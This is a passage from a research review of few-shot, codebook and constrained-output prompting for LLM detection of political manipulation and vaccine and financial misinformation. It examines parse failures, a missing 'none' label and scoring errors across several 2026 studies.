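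The zero-shot prompt defined each category in a few words and asked for the category, a colon and a brief explanation. The few-shot prompt added two labelled examples per category, 12 in total, though the follow-up reports 12 to 18. The third prompt had fuller definitions, guiding questions and one worked example for each of the six categories. Madhavan and colleagues call it "In-Context Learning", but it is also a few-shot prompt, so "guided prompt" is a clearer name.

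### What counted as a failure

A text counted as a failure if its final result was "Inconclusive". The researchers read all 533 of these cases and sorted them into seven types.

| Failure type | What happened | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | The model gave no answer in any run, perhaps because of a safety filter | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Parse failure | The answer broke the format or used a label outside the six | 0 | 337 | 0 |
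| Incomplete input | The text was too short or fragmentary to judge | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Misclassification | The text was clearly manipulative but got no final label | 0 | 34 | 10 |
| False positive | The model tried to fit a neutral, off-topic text into a category | 0 | 29 | 3 |
| Neutral content | The model treated ordinary political talk as possible manipulation | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| Contradictory explanations | Different runs gave incompatible labels | 0 | 16 | 8 |
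| Total | | 13 | 476 | 44 |
| Share of 900 texts | | 1.4% | 52.9% | 4.9% |

Formatting explains most of the gap between the few-shot and guided prompts, but not all of it. Parse failures make up 337 (71%) of the few-shot prompt's failures. If a better scoring program had recovered all of those answers, the few-shot prompt would still have failed on 139 texts (15.4%), about three times as many as the guided prompt.

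It is unclear what the other 139 were, because the paper's rule conflicts with its examples. Under the rule, a text was inconclusive only if none of the six runs produced a valid label with an explanation. But the example of a misclassification is a post about incorrect voter registration forms that five of six "annotators", presumably the runs, correctly labelled as discrediting. Those five answers may have had the right label in the wrong format. If so, some of the "misclassifications" were also parse failures, and a better program would have recovered more than 337 texts.

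### Why these examples may have broken the format

Madhavan and colleagues suggest that examples without enough guidance on structure overwhelm the model's ability to produce output. Length alone can't be the reason, because the guided prompt had no parse failures even though it used almost as many tokens per text as the few-shot prompt (9,111 versus 9,830, according to the follow-up).

More helpfully, *FLARE* also says that the few-shot examples added prefixes and extra text, which drew the model away from the strict format. The scoring program rejected answers such as "Classification: Conspiracy", even where conspiracy was the right label. The paper doesn't print the examples, but if they were written in that style, the instructions specified one format, a dozen examples showed another, and the model followed the examples. Min and colleagues' finding that examples largely teach a model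 what an answer looks like would predict this.

Examples usually help models follow the requested answer format. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, found that examples helped open models keep to a requested pattern. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, saw one common formatting error drop from 49% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 25% with a few-shot prompt, although the two prompts were not run on matched questions. Scoring errors can hide this benefit. Dwivedi and Soni also saw parse failures rise with the number of examples until they fixed their parser.

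Madhavan and colleagues did not rewrite the same 12 examples in the required format and run them again, which would have been the obvious test. The guided prompt had a much lower failure rate, but it also had half as many examples, fuller definitions and added questions, so the result does not show what fixed the problem.

### Harmless texts and the missing "none" label

The prompts offered six kinds of manipulation but no "none" option, which many texts needed. The paper's examples of failures include a notice that filming isn't allowed in a building, an announcement of research funding, and a post thanking someone called Margaret for joining the writer in Washington. For a post praising Tennessee's record on innovation, the model's answers included "Not Applicable" and a sentence saying that the text contained no manipulation. These answers look right, but they counted as parse failures.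 The paper doesn't report how many of the 337 failures were of this kind.

All three prompts ran on the same 900 texts, and the zero-shot prompt failed only on the 13 texts that got no response from any prompt. It must therefore have given the Tennessee post and the funding announcement a manipulation label. Some of the answers counted as its successes were false alarms, and on those texts the few-shot prompt gave better answers even though they were counted as failures.

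Nobody can say how often this happened, because no human labelled the texts for manipulation. A low failure rate shows only that a program could read the answers, not that they were correct. The zero-shot prompt's answers were also concentrated in two categories, with 39.4% of the texts under emotion and 32.3% under discrediting. The team's follow-up used the guided prompt to create its benchmark labels, which it describes as synthetic and not validated by people. These labels put only 28% and 18% of the texts in the same two categories, so the two sets of labels must disagree on at least about a quarter of the texts.

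Adding a "none" label is the obvious fix, but models don't always use it. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions and offered "none-of-them" instead. On questions about children's stories, GPT-4 got 98.7% right when the answer was present and chose "none-of-them" 80.2% of the time when it was missing. On bank customers' queries, with the right topic missing from a list of 77, it chose "none-of-them" only 1.8% of the time. The models are old, and a list of 77 topics has many wrong answers that almost fit, but a list of six overlapping kinds of manipulation has some too.

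Defining the label may help. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) gave a model an "out of scope" category for texts that are "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit." The model put 891 of 1,000 out-of-scope queries in that category, along with 96 of 4,500 queries that belonged elsewhere. For manipulation, the definition would need to separate angry but fair criticism from an attempt to discredit someone, which is harder than recognising that a question has nothing to do with banking.

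A detector for posts may need a second extra label for texts that nobody could judge. For example, one of the incomplete inputs in *FLARE* was just "[NAME] you too!", and labeling it harmless would be a guess.

### Reading untidy answers

A tolerant parser is a scoring program that accepts small departures from the required format. For example, it could strip "Classification:" from the front of an answer and read the label that follows. This takes little effort, and a team can apply it to answers it has already collected without running the model again.

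It is needed well beyond *FLARE*. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a pattern-matching parser failed to find an answer on standard tests. With Llama-3 8B, the parser failed on 0.1% of school science questions but 25.2% of graduate-level ones. With the 70B version, it failed on 0.0% and 7.4%. The same parser can therefore fail at very different rates on two models or two tasks, and a comparison between prompts has the same weakness.

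Tolerating small formatting errors doesn't rescue every answer, though. Verma asked nine OpenAI and Anthropic models to fill in forms in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read easily. The prompt described the rules, but nothing enforced them. Failure rates ran from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most often, the model wrapped its answer in the marks that programmers put around code, which is harmless in itself. But when Verma removed the marks, only 48% of those answers passed. Most of the rest also broke a length limit.

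Similarly, a parser for the election posts that strips the prefix from "Classification: None" would still be left with "None", which isn't one of the six labels. A looser parser that searches for any of the six words would do worse, because it would label "this is not a conspiracy theory" as conspiracy.

### Limiting the output to valid labels

The third remedy acts while the model is writing. A schema specifies which fields an answer must have and which values each field may take. With constrained decoding, the software blocks every token that would violate the schema and rescales the probabilities of the others:

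p(token, constrained) = p(token) / Z for allowed tokens, and 0 for all others

Z is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. Suppose the model starts its answer with "Classification" with probability 0.6, "Conspiracy" with 0.3 and "Discrediting" with 0.1. If the schema allows only the six category names, Z is 0.4. The probability of "Conspiracy" then rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and that of "Discrediting" to 0.25, and the parse failure can't occur.

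Nguyen and colleagues prove that with the same prompt and the same prior reasoning, such a constraint cannot lower the probability of the correct answer, as long as the schema allows that answer. If the schema had only the six manipulation labels and the model had put the 0.6 on "None" instead of "Classification", "Conspiracy" would still have ended up at 0.75. The constraint would have turned a correct "None" into a confident false alarm, and the failure count would have gone down.

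This risk has appeared in experiments on other tasks. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models a social media post with its like and reply counts, but not the text of the replies, and asked how people were reacting. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials when it answered in free text, and in all 40 when a form required it to choose a sentiment. When the form also allowed "insufficient evidence", it invented none.

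Even with that option, the nine open models still invented reactions in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. Usman also used constrained decoding to make five open models follow the form, with "insufficient evidence" among the permitted values. In 203 trials, they never abstained on the fields that mattered. A team that adds a "none" label to its schema should therefore check that its model uses the label on texts known to be harmless.

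### Whether structured output works, and what it costs

Commercial services offer schemas as "structured output", and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends that social scientists use them instead of parsing free text. Schemas reduce invalid answers but don't eliminate them. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same texts with free-text answers and with a schema, and the schema cut invalid answers from 34 to 16. Some remained because the service sometimes fell back to unconstrained text. On the hate speech task, which had the most invalid free-text answers, the number fell from 24 of 498 to one.

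Accuracy barely changed in that test, with the median macro-F1 across tasks going from 0.669 to 0.676. The test is the closest recent comparison to the election experiment because its tasks also involve labelling short texts. It suggests that a schema would have prevented most of the parse failures in the election experiment with little loss of accuracy.

Other researchers have found larger drops in accuracy, mostly on tasks that need long reasoning. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested models on mathematics, science and logic questions. Asking for a format such as JSON lowered the average accuracy of all six open models. Most of the loss came from the request in the prompt, before any constraint applied. Three newer commercial models lost almost nothing from the request alone. The open models recovered most of the loss when they could reason freely first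 and format the answer afterwards.

The election prompts asked for the label before the explanation, so the model wrote no reasoning beforehand that a required format could disrupt. For direct labelling, model size seems to matter more. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) compared constrained and free answers on five classification datasets. With Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, the constraint changed 11.6% of answers from right to wrong on a dataset of banking queries and only 1.7% from wrong to right. It helped the same model slightly on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. With Gemma 4 31B, it changed the outcome for no more than 0.05% of texts in either direction on any dataset.

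An answer in a valid format can still be wrong. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models returned valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the schema changed the accuracy of three models by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

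## Vaccine and financial misinformation: what happens between zero and eight examples

Two projects from 2026 varied the number of examples and measured accuracy, which the election experiment couldn't measure without human labels. On WhatsApp messages about vaccines, a small model improved with more examples, up to about eight. Most models did little better than guessing on financial news, whether the prompt had zero, two or eight examples.

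### Vaccine messages from Brazil

The vaccine messages come from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil. For *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)*, Dos Santos, Reis and colleagues (2026) searched an archive of these groups for words such as "vacina" and for disguised spellings such as "v4c1n4". Removing near-duplicates left 80,257 messages. Four medical professionals labelled a random sample of 950.

The four annotators had first practised on 400 messages in three rounds, while the team refined the guidelines. A message counted as misinformation if at least three of the four labelled it that way, which gave 286 cases (30%). The annotators split two against two on another 84 messages, which the team counted as not misinformation. Agreement between the annotators (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.621, slightly higher than on MentalManip.

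The prompt contained none of those guidelines and did not define misinformation. It described the model as a health misinformation classifier, named the two labels (0 and 1), gave the examples and required a single-digit reply.

### Levelling off near eight examples

The team varied the number of examples on only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its macro-F1 rose clearly when the prompt went from no examples to a few, then levelled off at around eight, where it was 0.734. Beyond eight, the score fluctuated within its margin of variation.

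That margin is fairly wide. The standard deviation was 0.028 across test sets of 190 messages each, roughly what one would expect from chance differences between the test sets alone. A further gain of a point or two beyond eight examples could easily have gone unnoticed.

Dos Santos and colleagues then used eight examples for every other model and compared the results with older methods. The best older method was logistic regression on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and style. Logistic regression learns how much weight to give each number.

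| Detector | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.791 |
| GPT-5.1, eight examples | 0.786 |
| GPT-5.2, eight examples | 0.780 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, eight examples | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, eight examples | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, eight examples | 0.503 |
| Always "not misinformation" (calculated) | 0.411 |
| Qwen 30B, eight examples | 0.383 |

With eight labelled messages in its prompt, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, did about as well as logistic regression trained on about 760. The table doesn't show how much the eight examples contributed. GPT-5.1 might have scored as well with none, or better with thirty.

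Qwen 30B, an open model from Alibaba, scored below the constant baseline. The examples may have made its answers worse, or it may have failed to answer with a single digit as required, as models did with the election labels. A zero-shot score would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

There is also little reason to expect the number of examples that works best for one model to suit the others. It may not even suit the same model on another task. On Dwivedi and Soni's news topics, Llama 3.1 8B did far better with one example than with eight.

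### Why GPT-5.1 flagged so much

GPT-5.1 and logistic regression had similar macro-F1 scores but made very different errors. GPT-5.1 had a recall of 0.935 and a precision of 0.607. It caught about 267 of the 286 misinformation messages and wrongly flagged about 173 of the other 664. Logistic regression caught about 202 and wrongly flagged about 82.

Dos Santos and colleagues consider GPT-5.1 suitable for screening, where missing misinformation is unacceptable. Whether it is suitable depends on how common misinformation is. If only 5% of messages were misinformation and the error rates stayed the same, about one in six flagged messages would be misinformation.

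The missing definition may be one reason for the false alarms. Of the 20 models in the study, 18 flagged a furious message that blamed someone's refusal to buy vaccines for hundreds of thousands of deaths, and 17 flagged a call for violence against politicians that mentioned "genocidal vaccines". The medical professionals had labelled neither message as misinformation. They did label a one-line message that China had admitted its vaccines were not very effective as misinformation, but 16 models missed it.

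A person who knew only the everyday meaning of "misinformation" might well make the same mistakes. Dos Santos and colleagues attribute the missed messages to insinuation, framing and selective facts, so the label seems to depend on more than whether a statement is false. Eight examples can hardly show where such a label applies, which is a reason to give the model written rules.

However, the team never ran GPT-5.1 with a definition, so the cause remains uncertain. The mix of examples may also have played a role. GPT-5.1 flagged 46% of the messages, and if half of its examples were misinformation, it may have inferred that about half of all messages were. The paper doesn't give the mix. A similar effect may help explain why examples lowered scores in 12 of the 21 combinations of model and task in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*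 (2026), which suggests that examples from rare classes may distort a model's estimate of how common those classes are. But GPT-5 Chat flagged most harmless film dialogues without seeing any examples, so over-flagging can have other causes.

Some of the false alarms may also be defensible. The four medical professionals split evenly on whether 84 of the messages were misinformation. If GPT-5.1 flagged all 84, they account for nearly half of its 173 false alarms.

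### Financial news with one thing changed

The wording of a vaccine message often shows whether it is misinformation. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, built a test of financial misinformation in which the wording mostly shouldn't reveal it. They took Yahoo Finance headlines and summaries published between April and December 2025 and had GPT-4.1 make one of four kinds of change to each, so that it still read like ordinary financial news.

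| Change | Pairs | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 703 | Alibaba plans to raise $3.2 billion | Alibaba plans to raise $5.1 billion |
| Direction | 532 | An analyst downgrades Li Auto | An analyst upgrades Li Auto |
| Cause | 338 | Online sales drove Walmart's share price | Cost management drove it |
| Tone | 253 | Glaukos is growing despite headwinds | Glaukos shows "impressive resilience" |

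Two finance experts and two trained annotators checked the rewrites, and the team removed cases they could not agree on, leaving 1,826 pairs. The correct label is "true" for an original and "false" for an altered version, even when only the tone has changed. The "false" text in the Glaukos pair contains no false statement, so here too the label differs from its everyday meaning.

In the single-text task, the model classifies one text as true or false, with nothing to check it against. Half of the texts appear to be originals, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. No model scored higher than 53.6% without examples.

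In the paired task, the model gets both versions and names the kind of change. GPT-5 Mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, got 97.7% right. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models can explain what changed when they have a comparison but don't flag a plausible text as suspect without one. The two scores measure different skills, though, because the paired prompt identifies the original text. The model never has to decide what is false, so the high score mostly shows that it can compare two texts.

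### Zero, two and eight examples

The researchers then added examples to the single-text prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column counts the zero-shot answers that the scoring program could not read, which the researchers left out of the zero-shot accuracy.

| Model | No examples | Two | Eight | Unreadable with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0 | 49.3 | 50.2 | 1,099 |
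| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 827 |
| Qwen3 8B, direct answer | 53.0 | 50.2 | 49.9 | 441 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning first | 52.7 | 53.3 | 52.0 | 296 |
| Qwen3 32B, direct answer | 51.0 | 50.3 | 53.5 | 653 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning first | 51.5 | 53.0 | 54.4 | 489 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.8 | 56.4 | 55.2 | 975 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.7 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 208 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that smaller models get worse with more examples and larger ones improve. By their scoring, the three eight-billion-parameter entries declined slightly between zero and eight examples. But the zero-shot scores cover fewer texts, because almost every answer was readable only once the prompt had examples. If the test used both texts from all 1,826 pairs and unreadable answers counted as wrong, Llama 3.1 8B would have risen from about 36% to 50%, and every model in the table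 would have done better with eight examples than with none.

For Llama 3.1 8B, that improvement would only be in following the format of answering "true" or "false". Its accuracy and macro-F1 with eight examples (50.2% and 0.380) imply that it gave the same label to about 94% of the texts and had not learned to tell true ones from false ones.

GPT-5 Mini had the largest gain, from 45.2% to 57.7% (57.5% in the paper's main text). Over several thousand texts, 45.2% is too far below 50% to be chance. The prompt's wording may explain the low score. The model had to "check whether the following information is false" and answer true or false, so it could reasonably have answered "true" to mean that the information was false. If it had always read the question that way, reversing its answers would have given 54.8%, and the examples would have added only about three points beyond clarifying what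 the labels meant.

This can't fully explain the low scores, since Llama 3.1 70B still scored 47.2% after seeing two labelled examples. Perhaps some altered texts sounded more like normal news than the originals did. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, later used texts from the same benchmark and asked the clearer question of whether the information was "true or false". Their six Qwen2.5 models scored between 49% and 53% without examples, and between 50% and 56% with two.

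GPT-4.1 did best with two examples, but it scored just 0.2 points higher than with eight, a difference of about seven texts. The two-example prompts may also have had an unfair advantage. The team wrote one for each of the four kinds of change, and each prompt showed an original text with its altered version. If the team used each prompt only on texts with the matching kind of change, the prompt showed the model which kind to look for, which a real user wouldn't know. The eight-example prompt covered all four kinds.

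### Whether reasoning models gain more

Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. Jiang and colleagues report that the reasoning versions benefited more from examples, but only two pairs of models in the table allow this comparison. With two examples, the reasoning versions gained 0.6 and 1.5 points, while the direct versions lost 2.8 and 0.7. With eight, the two 32B versions gained almost the same, 2.9 points with reasoning and 2.5 without. If unreadable answers counted as wrong, the direct 32B version would have gained more than the reasoning version, about 12 points compared with 10.

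Examples could help a reasoning model by correcting a wrong assumption about the current date. One model assumed in its written reasoning that the year was 2023, and it labeled a text about a 2025 earnings call "false" on the grounds that the call had not happened yet. The answer counted as correct because the text had been altered, but the same reasoning would reject every true article in the dataset. The eight-example prompt includes a text about Walmart's share price in 2025 labeled "true", which could lead a reasoning model to drop the assumption. Nobody has compared the written reasoning with and without examples to see if this happens.

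Results from other tasks give little support to the idea that adding examples generally helps. In *Absurd World* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved every problem in a set of logic tasks without examples, but only 88% to 98% with them, depending on the rules. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that strong models rarely did better with eight worked examples than with none, and that the examples mainly helped with the output format.

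*TextReasoningBench* (2026) is closer to misinformation detection because it tests text classification. When Qwen3-8B sorted news by topic, four examples added 7.75 points to its macro-F1 with a direct prompt but only 1.07 with a chain-of-thought prompt. The direct prompt started with a lower score, so it had more room to improve. Any extra benefit for reasoning models on the financial test is therefore small and may not carry over to other tasks.

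### Facts that examples can't supply

One pair of texts from the financial benchmark shows why neither examples nor reasoning helped much. Hoang and Nguyen point out that the original reports an 11.2% rise in Hilton's shares since its last earnings report, while the altered version gives 0.6%. The texts are otherwise identical and both numbers are plausible, so nothing in either text shows which is right.

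With equal numbers of original and altered texts, the probability that a given text has been altered is:

p(altered | text) = p(text | altered) / [p(text | altered) + p(text | original)]

If small rises like 0.6% are 1.2 times as common in altered texts as in originals, the probability that a text with such a rise is altered is 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55%. Even a perfect reader who always chose the more likely label would be right only 55% of the time on these texts. Examples can improve a model's estimates of the two probabilities on the right by showing what kinds of changes to expect, but an example about Alibaba contains no information about Hilton's share price.

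To do better, a model needs information about what happened, but most of the models tested came out before most of the articles did.

Changes of direction and cause often pose the same problem, because an analyst could just as well have upgraded Li Auto as downgraded it. Changes of tone are different because the exaggerated wording is visible in the text. A detector that classified every text in the 253 tone pairs correctly and guessed on the rest would be about 57% accurate, close to the best scores with examples. This may be a coincidence, and scores for each kind of change would help show whether it is. Some other altered texts can also be detected from the text alone. In one, NVIDIA's shares are down more than 1,200% over three years, which is impossible.

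Fine-tuning seems at first to contradict this account. Hoang and Nguyen trained Qwen2.5 models on labelled texts from the benchmark, and even the smallest, with half a billion parameters, reached 96% on held-out texts. Their system won a public competition on the benchmark with 95.4% and 96.3% on its two test sets. GPT-4.1 with two examples scored 55.2% and 57.0% on the same sets.

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning taught the models subtle linguistic cues of manipulation, but their error analysis points at least partly to memorisation. The mistakes were concentrated in stories with neither version in the training data. Because the researchers split the texts at random, one version of a story could be in the training set and the other in the test set. A model that had memorised the first version and its label could then predict the label of the second. The models may also have learned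 to recognise GPT-4.1's writing style, since GPT-4.1 wrote every altered text and none of the originals. If memorisation explains much of the result, fine-tuning worked because it supplied the missing facts, and it would help far less with future news.

### One model on both tests

With eight examples, Llama 3.1 8B had a macro-F1 of 0.734 on the vaccine messages and 0.380 on the financial texts, so the different curves can't be due only to different models.

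The vaccine messages contained many more cues that the model could use. Those labelled as misinformation had nearly three times as many capital letters as the others, more than twice as many exclamation marks and about four times as many emojis. People had also debated many of the claims publicly for years before Meta released the model. Examples could therefore direct the model to differences in style or to facts it had learned in training. The financial rewrites were meant to remove differences in style, and the facts were too recent for the model to have learned them.

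Small models can also make good use of examples. In *TextReasoningBench*, four examples often raised Qwen3-8B's scores by more than 10%, while GPT-5.2's typically rose by 1% to 3%. But eight examples didn't improve Qwen3-8B's results on the financial texts when it answered directly.

The financial test also stopped at eight examples, so it can't show whether scores level off there. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell 1.3 points with two examples, then rose 9.5 points between two and eight. Testing it with only two examples would have suggested that examples made it worse.

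## Ten news and tweet datasets: examples, written codebooks and fine-tuning compared

Researchers working on the vaccine and financial texts varied the number of examples but kept the instructions the same. In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2026) varied both on ten datasets in five languages, and also fine-tuned the same models. They conclude that fine-tuning usually beats prompting, and that a codebook (written rules for assigning labels) is generally the best kind of prompt. Their scores support the first conclusion better than the second, and some of them look wrong.

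### Four tasks and five kinds of prompt

Two of the datasets are about hyperpartisan news, which covers real events in an extremely one-sided way. One has full articles and the other headlines. Three contain fake and genuine news, in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Three contain tweets about COVID-19 in Arabic, Bulgarian and English, labelled harmful or not. The last two contain news items labelled left, centre or right.

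The prompted models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. All three are small open models from 2024, so their scores don't show how well current models perform.

| Prompt | What it contained |
|---|---|
| General | A role such as "hyperpartisan news expert", the question, the labels and the answer format |
| Expert definition | The general prompt plus a short definition written with a political scientist |
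| Codebook | A definition and, for most tasks, lists of features typical of each label |
| Guided chain of thought | A series of questions to answer in writing before giving the label |
| Few-shot | The general prompt plus one to ten labelled examples |

The hyperpartisan codebook contrasts emotional words with neutral ones, "us vs them" language with third-person objectivity, and partisan sources with a range of reputable ones. It mentions rhetorical devices such as exaggeration, but the model gives only one verdict on the whole text and doesn't name the devices.

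Maggini and colleagues adjusted the wording of their prompts by hand, using training data. Early versions used numbers as labels. Switching to word labels and a fixed answer line cut unreadable answers by about 99%. The researchers counted the few that remained as wrong.

### Random and diverse examples

The team chose examples in two ways. The first was to draw them at random. The second used a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours sets whose members differ from one another. It starts by turning each candidate text into an embedding and measuring how similar every pair of embeddings is. The probability of choosing a set Y is then:

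P(Y) = det(K_Y) / det(K + I)

K is the table of similarities between all candidates, K_Y is the part covering the texts in Y, I is the identity matrix, and det is the determinant. The denominator is the same for every set, so sets with a larger det(K_Y) are more likely.

When there are two texts, each has a similarity of 1 to itself and s to the other, so the determinant is 1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s². Two reports of the same rally might have a similarity of 0.9, which gives a determinant of 0.19. A rally report and an article about vaccines might have a similarity of 0.2, which gives 0.96, so the process is about five times as likely to pick this pair. It never picks two identical texts together, because their determinant is zero.

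*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that such methods measure only surface diversity in the embeddings and ignore what the model already knows. In detection, they may also penalize useful pairs of examples. A fair report on a senator and a smear of the same senator may have very similar embeddings, so the determinant would penalize the pair, even though the two together would show where the boundary lies.

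### No steady gain from more examples

Maggini and colleagues report weighted F1, which differs from macro-F1 in that larger classes count for more. These are the scores on hyperpartisan news with random examples:

| Model and texts | None | One | Four | Nine | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, articles | 0.678 | 0.751 | 0.623 | 0.631 | 0.587 |
| Mistral, articles | 0.686 | 0.716 | 0.741 | 0.780 | 0.771 |
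| Qwen, articles | 0.780 | 0.718 | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.783 |
| Llama, headlines | 0.742 | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.811 | 0.798 |
| Mistral, headlines | 0.607 | 0.776 | 0.614 | 0.690 | 0.691 |
| Qwen, headlines | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.681 | 0.696 | 0.704 |

On articles, the best number of examples depended on the model. Llama's results supported using only one, while Mistral's score peaked at 0.784 with seven.

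The most obvious possible explanation for Llama's decline is prompt length. The articles average about 735 tokens and the headlines 13. It is unclear whether "ten" examples means ten per class or ten in total. The paper describes the counts as per class, but the diverse sets come in twos for tasks with two labels and in threes for tasks with three, which suggests totals. Ten articles plus the one to be judged make a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, and twenty make one of about 15,500. All three models accept more than that. The team's program might have truncated long prompts to save memory, though the paper doesn't mention it. But truncation would probably have hurt Mistral and Qwen too, and neither did worse with ten examples than with one.

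Llama's score also fell on Arabic tweets, which average only about 70 tokens, from 0.745 with one example to 0.612 with ten, while Mistral's rose from 0.511 to 0.679. So the decline doesn't require a long prompt, though a long prompt may have made it worse. On the articles, Llama's F1 and accuracy with ten examples (0.587 and 0.635) imply that it gave the same label to roughly 84% of them, compared with about 63% with one example. The articles are split evenly between the two labels, so Llama had drifted towards one answer, much as GPT-3 did in Zhao and colleagues' early tests.

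Choosing diverse examples did not consistently improve scores. With ten examples on the articles, diversity raised Llama's score from 0.587 to 0.696 but lowered Mistral's from 0.771 to 0.687. Diverse examples sometimes made results more stable. With eight examples on the articles, the standard deviation of Llama's F1 was 0.013 for diverse sets and 0.089 for random ones.

### What the codebooks changed

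The next table shows how much each model's F1 changed when the codebook replaced the general prompt, with no examples in either.

| Dataset | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan articles | +0.070 | +0.008 | +0.030 |
| Hyperpartisan headlines | −0.027 | +0.099 | +0.015 |
| Harmful tweets, English | +0.032 | +0.033 | +0.002 |
| Harmful tweets, Arabic | +0.006 | +0.071 | −0.019 |
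| Harmful tweets, Bulgarian | +0.163 | +0.071 | +0.065 |
| Fake news, English | +0.024 | +0.029 | +0.013 |
| Fake news, Portuguese | +0.064 | +0.031 | −0.007 |
| Fake news, Spanish | −0.043 | 0.000 | −0.047 |
| Political leaning, CheckThat | −0.055 | −0.050 | −0.027 |
| Political leaning, Qbias | −0.102 | −0.042 | −0.025 |

The codebook helped in 18 of the 30 cases, with the largest gains on the Bulgarian tweets. Mistral made about 36 fewer errors on those tweets with the codebook, but only about ten of the 325 are harmful, so most of the improvement must have come from flagging fewer harmless tweets. A user may well want fewer false alarms, but this improvement doesn't show that the codebook taught the model to recognise harm.

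Political leaning is the only task on which every model got worse. Maggini and colleagues infer that explicit rules can't capture the cultural nuances of American politics. But the codebook printed in their appendix for this task contains no rules. It has the same three sentences about left, centre and right as the expert-definition prompt, rearranged under headings, with the answer format written as one line instead of three. Llama scored 0.419 on the Qbias items with the definition and 0.324 with the codebook. If the printed prompt is the one they used, the layout or the answer format lowered Llama's score by nearly 0.1, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether detailed rules help with political leaning.

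Guided chain of thought had mixed results too. It raised Llama's score on the hyperpartisan articles from 0.678 to 0.792 and gave Mistral the best prompted result on English fake news, 0.623. But on the English tweets it lowered Mistral's score from 0.720 to 0.252 and the other two models' scores by about 0.2. Maggini and colleagues mainly blame languages that are rare in the models' training data, but that can't explain such a large drop in English. Their prompt for the tweets may be at fault. In it, they ask the model whether a tweet is harmful but then have it check for signs of fake news, and they request both a written explanation and "only one label".

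A team writing a codebook needs labelled texts to catch such problems early. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), 20 people repeatedly revised their prompts without any correct labels to check against, and only nine had improved their accuracy after four or more rounds. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) takes a more systematic approach. It splits a codebook into context, task, definition and rules for borderline cases, then combines several versions of each into 50 prompts to test. With that design, the effect of a change in layout would not be mistaken for the effect of a change in content.

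### Spanish scores that look reversed

The expert definition had its largest effect on Spanish fake news, where it cut Qwen's F1 from 0.469 to 0.194. Maggini and colleagues suggest that the definition conflicted with the one Qwen had already learned. Given the other Spanish results, that explanation is hard to accept, and the drop was probably a scoring error.

Half of the Spanish test articles are fake, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Mistral got 14.5% with the general prompt. A model can only score that low if it separates real from fake articles well but the labels are swapped. Unreadable answers would normally push F1 well above accuracy on a balanced test, but Mistral's F1 (0.144) and accuracy (0.145) are almost identical, so unreadable answers don't explain the score.

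Qwen's accuracy jumps between two levels. With one to nine random examples it was between 64% and 68%, but with ten it was 23.7%. With diverse examples it was between 21% and 24% at every count. Adding a tenth random example is very unlikely to lower accuracy by more than 40 points. It is more likely that the scoring program swapped "true" and "fake" in some of the runs, though only the original outputs could confirm this.

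With the general prompt, Qwen's F1 was far above its accuracy (0.469 against 0.335), which means that many answers were unreadable. With the expert definition, the two figures were close together and about 80% of the answers were wrong. If the labels were swapped in that run, swapping them back would make about 80% of the answers right, and the definition did not make the results worse.

### Fine-tuning against prompting

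The team fine-tuned each model on the training part of each dataset by training a small set of added weights. The table shows the best score any of the three models reached with any prompt, and the best score any of them reached after fine-tuning. The baseline is the weighted F1 of always giving the most common label, calculated from the label shares in the paper.

| Dataset | Training texts | Baseline | Best prompted | Best fine-tuned |
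|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan articles | 645 | 0.333 | 0.810 | 0.820 |
| Fake news, Spanish | 676 | 0.333 | 0.679 | 0.823 |
| Harmful tweets, Bulgarian | 708 | 0.955 | 0.864 | 0.946 |
| Hyperpartisan headlines | 1,999 | unclear | 0.811 | 0.833 |
| Harmful tweets, English | 3,323 | 0.767 | 0.834 | 0.829 |
| Harmful tweets, Arabic | 3,624 | 0.767 | 0.851 | 0.867 |
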